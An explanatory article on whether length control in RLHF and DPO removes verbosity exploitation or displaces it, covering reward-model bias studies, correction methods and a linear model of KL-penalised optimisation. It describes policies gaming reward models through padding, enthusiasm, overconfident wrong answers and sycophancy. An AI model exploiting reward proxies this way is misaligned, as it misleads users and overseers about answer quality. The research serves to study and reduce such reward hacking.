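# Whether length control removes verbosity exploitation or shifts it to other features

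## What is length control, and what would count as success?

Length control is any change to a language model's training or evaluation that aims to stop an answer from scoring higher merely because it is longer. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers of chat models collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a scoring model to those comparisons, and train the language model to earn high scores. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although other AI models now supply many of the comparisons. The scores tend to rise with length, and models trained this way tend to write more. When the extra text raises the score without improving the answer, this is called verbosity exploitation.

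Many methods now try to stop models from getting higher scores just by writing longer responses. It is harder to tell whether these methods produce a better model, because training can also raise the score through a confident tone, bulleted lists or other features that they don't control.

### How comparisons become a score, and a score becomes behaviour

Researchers call the scoring model a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual design: a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state after the last token into a single number. (Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes.) To fit it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the formula gives the probability that an annotator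 picks A:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

An answer has a 50% chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, about 73% when it leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible; the loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected). This loss depends only on the gap between the scores, not on why the annotator chose the answer. If longer answers win somewhat more often than shorter ones, the reward model can therefore lower its loss by giving points for length, whether annotators liked the length itself or the information that came with it.

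The language model in training is the policy, a probability distribution over possible answers to each prompt. Two algorithms commonly train it against the reward model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples answers, makes those that score better than expected more likely, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. In RLHF, developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. KL divergence measures this distance.

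Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model. The reward is implicit in the policy. DPO in effect scores each answer by β × log(its probability under the policy / its probability under the starting model), where β sets how closely the policy must stay to the starting model, and puts those scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. Length can therefore raise an answer's reward under DPO too.

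Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a prompt from a policy and keeps the one with the highest reward score. It doesn't train the policy further, so it is an easy way to find out which kinds of answer a reward model scores highest.

### Why length pays

Part of the reason is taste. Lambert writes that average users often prefer a longer, complete answer to a terse one, and to someone judging quickly it can feel more thorough or trustworthy. Sometimes the longer answer is also more helpful, which complicates the problem.

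Language models that judge which of two answers is better also tend to prefer the longer one. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. They tested the baseline, a version of GPT-4, against its own ordinary answers and changed only the instruction about length. It won 22.9% of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Some of that difference may reflect useful detail, but a benchmark whose scores move 41 points because of one line in the prompt is a poor guide to which model is better.

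### A reward for nothing but length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) rewarded a policy for length alone, without using a reward model. They worked with Llama-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 human-labeled examples of long answers to general questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions from the Stack Exchange forums, labeled by upvotes; the experiment used 100,000 pairs. RLCD supplied 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, which its creators produced by prompting a model for better and worse answers.

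Each run began from a model after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers and involves no reward. One copy went through PPO with an ordinary learned reward model. Another received this reward instead:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

The target length L is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The reward is highest when the answer is exactly L tokens long and decreases as the answer gets shorter or longer. It does not depend on the question or the answer's content. Twelve simulated annotators, all using OpenAI models, then compared each policy with its starting point on 500 held-out prompts.

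| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens at the start | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, learned reward | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens, length-only reward | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Win rate over the start, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the start, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate over the start, longest of eight samples | 48% | 57% | 52% |

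The length-only reward scored within two points of the learned reward on every dataset, and one point higher on two of them. So on this measure, the learned reward models added almost nothing beyond what counting words would provide.

The length-only policy had evidently changed in some way besides length, so its wins don't show that the annotators simply picked the longer text. The last row of the table comes from a control in which Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy, but they lost slightly more often than they won. Singhal and colleagues hypothesize that the KL penalty led the policy to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive, because repetitive filler would have taken it far from its starting model. When they removed the penalty, answers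 on WebGPT and RLCD grew even longer and the win rates dropped to 53% and 51%, which fits the hypothesis, though on Stack the change made hardly any difference. If they are right, pressure for length can also produce other qualities, and a control that removes the pressure may remove some of those as well.

The same experiments suggest how a reward model turns a mild preference for length in its training data into a strong one in its scores. In the data, the longer answer won only modestly more often than chance, at 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the learned reward was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through reward-model training and found that the gap in scores stayed near zero on most of them. The pairs with large gaps followed the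 rule that longer is better, including most of those on which the reward model was confidently wrong.

When the researchers compared only answers in the same 20-token band of length, they could attribute 2% of PPO's gain in reward on WebGPT to features other than length, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were near the length limit from the start. DPO also lengthened answers on all three datasets, from 100 tokens to 164 on WebGPT. But a reward model for harmlessness gave somewhat lower scores to longer answers, and PPO against it did not make answers longer, perhaps because a brief refusal is often harmless.

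These were small models by present standards, and Singhal and colleagues point out that the simulated annotators may themselves have favoured length. More recently, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested, but not all in the same direction. An older model, built on the DeBERTa language model, favoured verbose answers. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data against verbosity, penalised it so heavily that a concise wrong answer could outscore a correct one.

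### Where developers can control length

Developers can intervene at five points.

- In the preference data, they can discard pairs until longer and shorter answers win equally often at each size of length gap, as Singhal and colleagues did.
- In the reward model, they can train it to predict length alongside quality so as to pull the two apart, an approach that Dubois and colleagues describe.
- In the score, they can leave the training of the reward model alone and correct its output when it rates an answer, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does.
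- In policy training, they can charge for each token, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did by subtracting λ × (number of tokens / 100) from the reward, where a larger λ makes length more expensive.
- In evaluation, they can adjust the result for the difference in length between the answers.

The best-known adjustment of the last kind is the length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues devised for AlpacaEval. It estimates how often the judge would have picked a model's answers had they been as long as the baseline's. The calculation has two steps. A logistic regression first predicts the judge's choices from a sum of three terms:

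model + length + instruction

The model term measures how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term measures how hard the instruction is. The length term is a coefficient times tanh(length difference / its standard deviation). Because tanh flattens out, each further increase in the length difference has a smaller effect. The second step sets the length term to zero, recomputes the predicted probabilities and averages them over all instructions.

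With this correction, the GPT-4 model's win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate is an estimate, whereas a matched-length comparison uses answers that are about equally long, either individually or on average for each policy. The correction also adjusts only for length, so other features that sway the judge still affect the win rate.

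### Six ways it can turn out

Shorter answers show that a control has reduced length, but not that it has made the answers better. To test that, a developer needs to compare answers from a policy trained with the control and one trained without it, measuring the change in true quality and in each off-target feature. Accuracy on questions with known answers can serve as a proxy for true quality. Off-target features are surface features that the control does not address. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text, which are easier to measure than confidence or flattery.

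Displacement occurs when length control makes the policy exploit an off-target feature instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They formally define the possible outcomes, which can be laid out in a grid, and prove theorems about which tests can tell them apart.

| | Off-target features stay the same | An off-target feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Real improvement | Improvement with some displacement |
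| Quality stays the same | No effect | Displacement without benefit |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful displacement |

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. Without length control, the policy writes ninety words on choosing a pan and the merits of fresh eggs, then gives the time, ten to twelve minutes, in the last sentence. If length control has no effect, the answer stays much the same. Four shorter answers illustrate other outcomes.

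- "Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water for a large egg, a little longer at high altitude." This is a real improvement: the time comes first, and the one useful qualification is there.
- "Great question! Ten to twelve minutes in boiling water! Your egg will be amazing!" The time is still right and easier to find than before, but the enthusiasm is new. This is improvement with some displacement.
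- "Exactly seven minutes. This works for every egg, every time." A large egg would still have a soft yolk. The answer has traded length for certainty and become wrong, which is harmful displacement.
- "Until the yolk is firm." Nothing has taken the place of length, but the answer no longer helps. This is overcorrection, in which the control goes so far that short answers win even when they are worse.

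All four answers would pass a check on token count. An accuracy check would reject the seven-minute answer but pass both the first answer and the enthusiastic one. Telling those two apart would require counting exclamation marks or praise.

A single answer can only illustrate an outcome, because both measurements are averages over many prompts, and even then small changes in either may be noise. Under Lamparth and colleagues' definition, a change in a feature counts as displacement only if the feature makes no difference to quality when the other features are held fixed, so extra caution about a dangerous drug interaction would not qualify. The "no effect" cell includes a policy whose answers became shorter while their measured quality and other features stayed the same. Whether that result is disappointing depends on whether the quality measure counts saving the reader time as an improvement.

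The measure of quality also needs to be somewhat independent of the reward, because a judge that uses the same criteria as the reward model will tend to give high scores to whatever the policy has learnt to exploit. Lamparth and colleagues therefore advise estimating the change in quality with a judging procedure that does not share the reward's specification.

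## Does length control remove the dependence on length itself?

A length control can remove nearly all the link between length and score across a large collection of answers but still leave the score dependent on length among answers to the same prompt. Whether a control seems to work therefore depends on which answers the test compares.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

Researchers measure the link between length and score in two ways. The pooled correlation covers all answers to all prompts together. The within-prompt correlation compares only answers to the same prompt and is then averaged over prompts. Singhal and colleagues measured within-prompt correlations, using eight answers per prompt.

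Best-of-N sampling responds only to differences within a prompt, because it never compares an answer about fuses with an answer about refrigerators. The same is true of policy training with a KL penalty. Lamparth and colleagues give the formula for the policy that such training would produce if it worked perfectly:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(score / β)

Here β is the strength of the KL penalty. If a reward model gave five extra points to every answer to one prompt, all those answers would be upweighted by the same factor, so the policy would not change. The Bradley-Terry loss would not change either, because it only compares answers to the same prompt. The training data therefore don't determine whether answers to one prompt should score higher overall than answers to another, but the pooled correlation still includes those differences.

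Suppose a reward model scores two answers to each of two questions. A straight line fitted to the four scores against answer length rises by 1.8 points per 100 tokens, and a developer subtracts 1.8 points from each score for every 100 tokens in the answer.

| Question | Tokens | Score | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does a fuse do? | 100 | 2 | 0.2 |
| What does a fuse do? | 200 | 3 | −0.6 |
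| How does a refrigerator work? | 300 | 6 | 0.6 |
| How does a refrigerator work? | 400 | 7 | −0.2 |

Before the correction, the pooled correlation between length and score is 0.98, and the longer answer to each question scores one point higher. Afterwards, the pooled correlation is exactly zero, but the shorter answer to each question scores 0.8 points higher, so the within-prompt correlation has changed from +1 to −1. Much of the original trend arose because the refrigerator answers were both longer and higher-scoring than the fuse answers. Within each question, 100 extra tokens raised the score by only one point, but the correction subtracted 1.8 points for them.

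### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, proposed a correction of this type, with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's underlying quality and a bonus that depends only on its length in characters. To estimate the bonus, they use a standard smoothing method called LOWESS:

1. For each answer, take the third of the data closest to it in length, and give the closest answers the most weight.
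2. Fit a straight line of score against length through those answers, and read off its value at the answer's own length.
3. Repeat the fit three times, giving less weight to answers whose scores lie far from the curve.
4. Subtract the curve's value from the answer's score.

The method needs no new training and corrects 300,000 scores in about 30 seconds on a single processor. But it recovers the underlying quality only if longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones. If they are better, subtracting the curve removes credit they deserve. Huang and colleagues therefore include a constant that lets the user subtract more or less of the curve.

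They tested the curve on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. It raised the average score by 2.93 points, or 3.11 when they also applied a fixed penalty for each character. The average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.293 to 0.023. The fixed penalty alone reduced it only to 0.209, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be severe for one and trivial for another.

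They also trained policies with DPO. For each of about 60,000 prompts, a reward model scored five answers from the policy, which then learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest. The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, followed by the average answer length in characters. FsfairX and GRM are reward models.

| Policy and reward model | Before DPO | Uncorrected reward | Fixed penalty | Fitted curve |
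|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 23.9%; 1,967 | 41.8%; 2,404 | 50.0%; 1,989 | 51.4%; 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 23.9%; 1,967 | 41.0%; 2,438 | 48.4%; 1,996 | 50.5%; 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 47.0%; 1,521 | 62.8%; 2,365 | 67.5%; 1,491 | 69.5%; 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 47.0%; 1,521 | 63.2%; 2,106 | 66.3%; 1,426 | 70.5%; 1,780 |

This experiment involved choosing between answers to the same prompt, so the curve must have changed the within-prompt rankings, and in the intended direction. The Llama policies' answers became slightly shorter. The Gemma policies' answers still grew by about 17%, though much less than with the uncorrected reward. Average scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following fell in every DPO run, but less with the curve. With Gemma and GRM, for instance, the average dropped from 63.7 to 55.3 with the uncorrected reward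 and to 58.3 with the corrected one.

### Removing a length direction from the reward model

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* treats the reward model as a black box, whereas *One Bias After Another* describes a correction that works inside the model. A reward model computes its score from an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. The correction searches for a direction in the space of these states that distinguishes long answers from short ones.

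To find it, the researchers collect long and short answers to the same prompts, average the final internal states of each group, and subtract one average from the other. They scale the difference to length one and call it p. For any new answer with state h, they then remove the part that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p·h) p

The dot product p·h measures how far the state lies in the length direction. If the last layer computes the score as w·h, where w is a list of fixed weights, the corrected score is w·h − (p·h)(w·p). The correction therefore subtracts more from answers whose states lie further along p, in proportion to the weight the last layer gives that direction. Since the long and short answers come from the same prompts, p reflects the differences that best-of-N and policy training respond to.

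Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal states removes length only to the extent that the model represents length along that direction. To check this, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell long answers from short ones using the model's internal states. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random long answer above a random short one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Across five reward models, the AUC was between 0.84 and 1.00. After they removed the direction the classifier had used, a new classifier scored between 0.51 and 0.66 on four of the models. On the smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, it still scored 0.77, so a good deal of information about length remained.

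### Both corrections on 64 answers per prompt

Lamparth and colleagues compared the two corrections under best-of-64 selection. Three of them also worked on *One Bias After Another*, which reports the same experiment, so they were testing their own method against a competitor's.

A small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. The researchers fitted each correction on some prompts and tested it on 512 others from AlpacaEval and 807 others from GSM8K. They used five reward models: the older DeBERTa model, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family.

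The AlpacaEval test compared the answer each reward model picked after the correction with the one it picked before it. A length-controlled win rate above 50% means the correction helped.

| | DeBERTa | Allen 8B | Skywork Llama 8B | Skywork Qwen 8B | Skywork Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AlpacaEval: within-prompt correlation** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected | +0.168 | −0.061 | +0.134 | +0.065 | +0.088 |
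| Curve subtracted | +0.048 | −0.099 | −0.065 | −0.138 | −0.228 |
| Direction removed | +0.005 | −0.011 | +0.087 | +0.032 | +0.041 |
| **AlpacaEval: win rate over uncorrected** | | | | | |
| Curve subtracted | 50.4% | 48.7% | 50.1% | 48.2% | 51.2% |
| Direction removed | 54.4% | 46.2% | 51.5% | 51.7% | 51.8% |
| **GSM8K: within-prompt correlation** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected | +0.297 | +0.030 | +0.022 | −0.005 | −0.024 |
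| Curve subtracted | +0.015 | +0.146 | +0.112 | +0.134 | +0.074 |
| Direction removed | −0.005 | +0.001 | −0.007 | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| **GSM8K: correct answers selected** | | | | | |
| Uncorrected | 32.8% | 71.5% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Curve subtracted | 32.3% | 67.9% | 68.3% | 71.3% | 66.2% |
| Direction removed | 36.4% | 71.3% | 68.5% | 71.9% | 65.7% |

On AlpacaEval, subtracting the curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. All three Skywork models went from mildly favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones, as in the example of the fuse and the refrigerator. On GSM8K, all four newer models ended up favouring longer answers, more strongly than they had favoured either longer or shorter ones before the correction.

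The effect on the chosen answers was small. With the curve, two reward models picked significantly worse answers on AlpacaEval and two picked significantly better ones, but every win rate was within two percentage points of 50%. The clearest harm was on GSM8K, where the share of correct answers among the Allen model's selections fell by 3.6 percentage points.

Removing the length direction did better, reducing the average within-prompt correlation to 0.035 on AlpacaEval and 0.007 on GSM8K. Four of the five reward models also picked better answers on AlpacaEval. But changes in the correlation did not always match changes in answer quality. The Allen model's correlation moved closer to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, but its new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons with its old ones. With the curve, the smallest Skywork model developed the strongest preference for short answers in the table,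 yet its choices improved slightly.

The experiment has some limits. Lamparth and colleagues subtracted the whole curve and did not tune the constant that Huang and colleagues provide for each reward model. Best-of-64 is also only a rough substitute for policy training. Even the within-prompt correlation can hide a dependence on length, because it is an average over prompts. A reward model that favoured long answers to half the prompts and short answers to the other half could score zero. The researchers also did not measure off-target features, so the losses could come from overcorrection or from displacement.

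One likely reason Huang and colleagues still succeeded in training policies is that their two reward models favoured length strongly, so even an imprecise correction could help. In the later experiment, three of the four newer models had within-prompt correlations below 0.1 on AlpacaEval, which a curve fitted across prompts can easily overcorrect. The DeBERTa results fit this explanation, since that model had the strongest initial bias and the curve reduced it on both sets of prompts. Huang and colleagues also found that their method helped most with the most biased reward models. Neither paper tests the explanation directly.

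### Reward models that penalise length too much

Some reward models need a correction in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* shows this with three answers to each GSM8K problem. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted every problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times as long (477 words on average) without changing the answer.

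A reward model that scored only correctness would score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution was concise or verbose. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution higher, before and after the researchers removed the length direction.

| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
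|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Allen 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of about equal length. It appeared to do well on the verbose solutions only because the correct one was longer. Removing the length direction lowered its accuracy on them to near chance.

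The four newer models usually ranked the correct solution higher, but less often when it was verbose. The Allen model ranked the incorrect solution higher in 19% of the concise comparisons and 44% of the verbose ones. Removing the length direction closed most of the gap for three of the four models and barely changed their results on the concise solutions. For the fourth, Skywork Llama 8B, the improvement was small and not statistically significant.

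Some penalty for the verbose versions may be reasonable, since padding a solution to nearly three times its length adds little for the reader, and a small model may introduce mistakes when it rewrites its work. But the alternative here was a wrong answer, and padding alone should not make a wrong answer preferable.

The Allen model also shows how misleading the pooled correlation can be. On RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, the model's pooled correlation between length and score was +0.37, which looks like a preference for long answers. Removing the length direction raised the correlation to +0.44, as if the correction had made the bias worse. But on GSM8K, the same correction stopped the model from rejecting many correct answers for being long.

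### Balancing the data

In earlier work, Singhal and colleagues tried to prevent the dependence from forming by training new reward models on their length-balanced preference data, and then using those models to train new policies with PPO. The last row shows how often simulated annotators preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the ordinary reward model.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
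| Reward model accuracy, ordinary data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Reward model accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Within-prompt correlation, ordinary data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Within-prompt correlation, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Average tokens after PPO, ordinary data | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Average tokens after PPO, balanced data | not reported | 148 | 82 |
| Preferred over ordinary PPO | not reported | 57% | 44% |

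The results of balancing differed widely between datasets. On Stack, the correlation with length almost disappeared, and the policy beat the ordinary PPO policy while writing shorter answers than its starting model, which averaged 203 tokens. On WebGPT, the correlation also fell close to zero, but the reward model became barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Even when longer and shorter answers win equally often, a reward model can still learn mainly from the pairs where the longer answer wins, which Singhal and colleagues had found to be the easiest to learn.

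In a different change to the data, Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which an answer to the right prompt beat an answer taken from another prompt. Although this did not target length, the within-prompt correlations with length fell to 0.35, 0.37 and 0.43, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The policies' outputs became much shorter on WebGPT, averaging 139 tokens against 230 with ordinary PPO. On Stack they averaged 256, almost the same as with ordinary PPO, and on RLCD they lengthened to 112.

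According to Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues later found that balancing the data also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which annotators favoured the longer answer, an increase that overall accuracy can hide.

Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length during PPO. When they tripled the weight of the KL penalty, average answers on WebGPT fell from 230 tokens to 120. But the answers were still longer than the starting model's, and the researchers could attribute only 15% of the remaining gain in reward to anything other than length.

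### A length penalty inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, built a penalty into its loss. They began with the usual RLHF objective and subtracted α for every token. The ideal policy for that objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^((reward − α × length) / β)

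Solving this for the reward gives

reward = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + α × length + a term that depends only on the prompt

Park and colleagues put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The last term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels. If s is the implicit reward that ordinary DPO gives an answer, the new loss for each pair is

−log σ( s(chosen) − s(rejected) + α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) )

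where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The extra term lets length explain part of the annotator's choice, which leaves less for the policy to learn from it. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 50 tokens longer. At the start of training, when s is zero for both answers, length alone already predicts the choice with a probability of 62%. The pair then pulls on the policy with a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.50 in ordinary DPO. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62.

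Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, using human comparisons of dialogues from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and of short Reddit post summaries from TL;DR. The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens versus 76 for the dialogues, and 38 versus 35 for the summaries). Ordinary DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average, far outside the range of the training data. Park and colleagues link this increase in length to how the implicit reward extrapolates to answers unlike those in its training data.

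The penalty removed most of the increase in length. The policy's answers were still slightly longer on average than those of the model before DPO, so some of the bias towards longer answers remained.

The penalty's effect on quality is disputed. A GPT-4 judge compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. With the penalty, the win rate rose slightly on the dialogues and fell slightly on TL;DR, but Park and colleagues report that neither change was statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues count the paper among five in which true quality fell in at least one setting. If they mean the TL;DR result, the evidence is weak. With 256 answers, a win rate near 50% has a 90% margin of error of about five points, so a slight fall could easily be chance. GPT-4 also tends to favour longer answers, and the penalised policy wrote shorter ones, so the win rate may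 have fallen without any fall in true quality.

A comparison at matched length gives clearer evidence of a benefit. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short if a large β holds the policy close to its starting model. Park and colleagues compared such policies with length-penalised ones that had a smaller β and wrote answers of about the same average length. The penalised policies had win rates close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on TL;DR. They had also moved significantly further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence. Since the average lengths were about the same, the extra movement must have been largely in features other than length. The higher win rates don't show whether those features were better content or something else that the judge happens to reward.

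## Why would optimisation move to other features once length stops paying?

In a simple mathematical model, removing length from the reward increases the policy's use of another feature if training still moves the policy as far as before, if that feature is rarer in long answers, or if the control overcorrects and rewards brevity. Otherwise, use of that feature stays the same or falls along with length.

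### The best policy under a KL penalty

Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

As noted earlier, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability × e^(reward / β). Dividing by a number Z makes the probabilities of all answers to the prompt add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. For any policy q, the quantity that training maximises equals

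β × log Z − β × KL(q, best policy)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when q is the best policy and positive otherwise, so no other policy does as well. Physicists and control theorists used this formula before anyone trained chatbots with it, and Dymetman writes that language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

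The formula only reweights answers that the starting model could already write. An extra point of reward makes an answer about 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers if β is 1, and about 7.4 times as likely if β is 0.5. Features that occur together in the starting model's answers therefore tend to increase or decrease together, even when the reward depends on only one of them.

### From weights to behaviour

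To see how far each feature moves, we can describe every answer to a prompt by a few numbers, such as its length and amount of formatting, each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. We assume that these numbers follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, which has ones on its diagonal and the correlations between features elsewhere. We also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, c'φ, where φ lists the features, c lists their weights, and the prime turns a column into a row.

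The best policy is then proportional to

e^(−½ φ'Σ⁻¹φ) × e^(c'φ / β)

Completing the square turns the exponent into −½ (φ − Σc/β)' Σ⁻¹ (φ − Σc/β) plus a constant. That is another normal distribution with the same covariance, but its mean has moved from zero to

shift = Σc / β

For two normal distributions with the same covariance, the KL divergence is half of shift' Σ⁻¹ shift, so

KL = c'Σc / (2β²)

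With only two features, the first formula is easy to use without matrices:

shift of formatting = (weight on formatting + correlation × weight on length) / β

### Spare optimisation

Suppose length has a weight of 1 in the reward and formatting has a weight of 0.5, the two are uncorrelated, and β is 1.

| | Shift in length | Shift in formatting | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of 1 on length, β = 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
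| No weight on length, β = 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| No weight on length, trained on until the KL matches the first row | 0 | 1.12 | 0.625 |

Deleting the length term from the reward does not change how much formatting the policy uses. The policy ends up closer to its starting model because it has less reward to gain by moving away. If the developer then lowers β, here to about 0.45, and trains until the policy has moved as far as before, all of that movement goes into formatting.

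A developer might do this deliberately, because the policy has barely changed or its reward looks disappointing. It can also happen automatically. Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a term usually changes the scale of the reward, and that PPO systems often divide rewards by their standard deviation to keep training stable. Unless the KL penalty is rescaled too, this is equivalent to multiplying β by that standard deviation. In the linear model, a reward with a standard deviation of one produces a KL divergence of 1/(2β²), whatever its weights. Rescaling would therefore shift all of length's share of that divergence to the remaining features. In the example, formatting would shift by 0.45 before the length term is removed and by 1 afterwards.

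Some of the remaining features may be desirable. If the reward also put a weight of 0.5 on correctness, removing length and continuing training to the original KL would raise both formatting and correctness from 0.5 to 0.87, so the policy would improve even though some of the optimisation moved to formatting. Park and colleagues' comparison at matched length was similar, since their length-penalised policies used a smaller β and moved further from the starting model. Under the linear model, the extra movement would go to every other feature their preference data rewarded, in proportion to its weight.

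### Correlated features

A feature's correlation with length can move it even when β stays the same. The next table, also illustrative, pairs length with one other feature at a time. Confidence has a weight of 0.3 and a correlation of −0.4 with length, as it might if cautious answers use extra words for caveats. Formatting has a weight of 0.5 and a correlation of +0.6, since longer answers have more room for headings and lists. β is 1 throughout.

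| Weight on length | Shift in confidence | Shift in formatting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

In the first row, the policy becomes slightly less confident than its starting model, even though confidence increases the reward. The reward also favours long answers, which tend to be cautious, and this effect outweighs the direct reward for confidence. Without the length term, confidence rises to 0.3. Penalising length raises it to 0.7 because the policy is then pushed towards shorter, less cautious answers.

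Deleting the length term, by contrast, cuts the shift in formatting from 1.1 to 0.5, because more than half of the original shift came from the pressure for length. The policy's answers still get longer, by 0.3 standard deviations, because well-formatted answers tend to be long. Some growth in length can therefore remain after a control even if the reward does not favour length itself. This could partly explain the growth that remained in Huang and colleagues' Gemma policies.

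Overshooting also affects features that have no weight in the reward. If confidence had no weight, rewarding length would lower confidence to −0.4, and removing the length term would return it to zero, the starting model's level. Only a penalty on length would raise it above that level, and a length weight of −1 would raise it to 0.4.

A feature that correlates positively with length can still increase after length control if optimisation moves to it. In the formatting example, the original policy has a KL divergence of 0.925. Using all of it on formatting would shift formatting by 1.36, compared with 1.1 before the control. In the linear model, whenever only one rewarded feature remains and the KL stays the same, that feature ends up at least as high as before, because optimising it alone moves it as far as that KL allows.

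Displacement therefore requires spare optimisation, a feature that correlates negatively with length, or a length penalty that overshoots, and their effects can add up. A developer can check the correlations before training by sampling several answers to each prompt from the starting model.

For some features, the likely direction of the correlation with length is already known. Counts of bullet points, headings and exclamation marks tend to rise with length, because longer answers have room for more of them. Lamparth and colleagues expect confidence to fall with length, because a length penalty discourages hedging, and a per-token penalty in their own training run did make the policy state higher confidence. They also studied sycophancy, using 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that sided with the author were about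 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. If a reward model favours such answers, or a length control rewards brevity, the linear model predicts more sycophancy.

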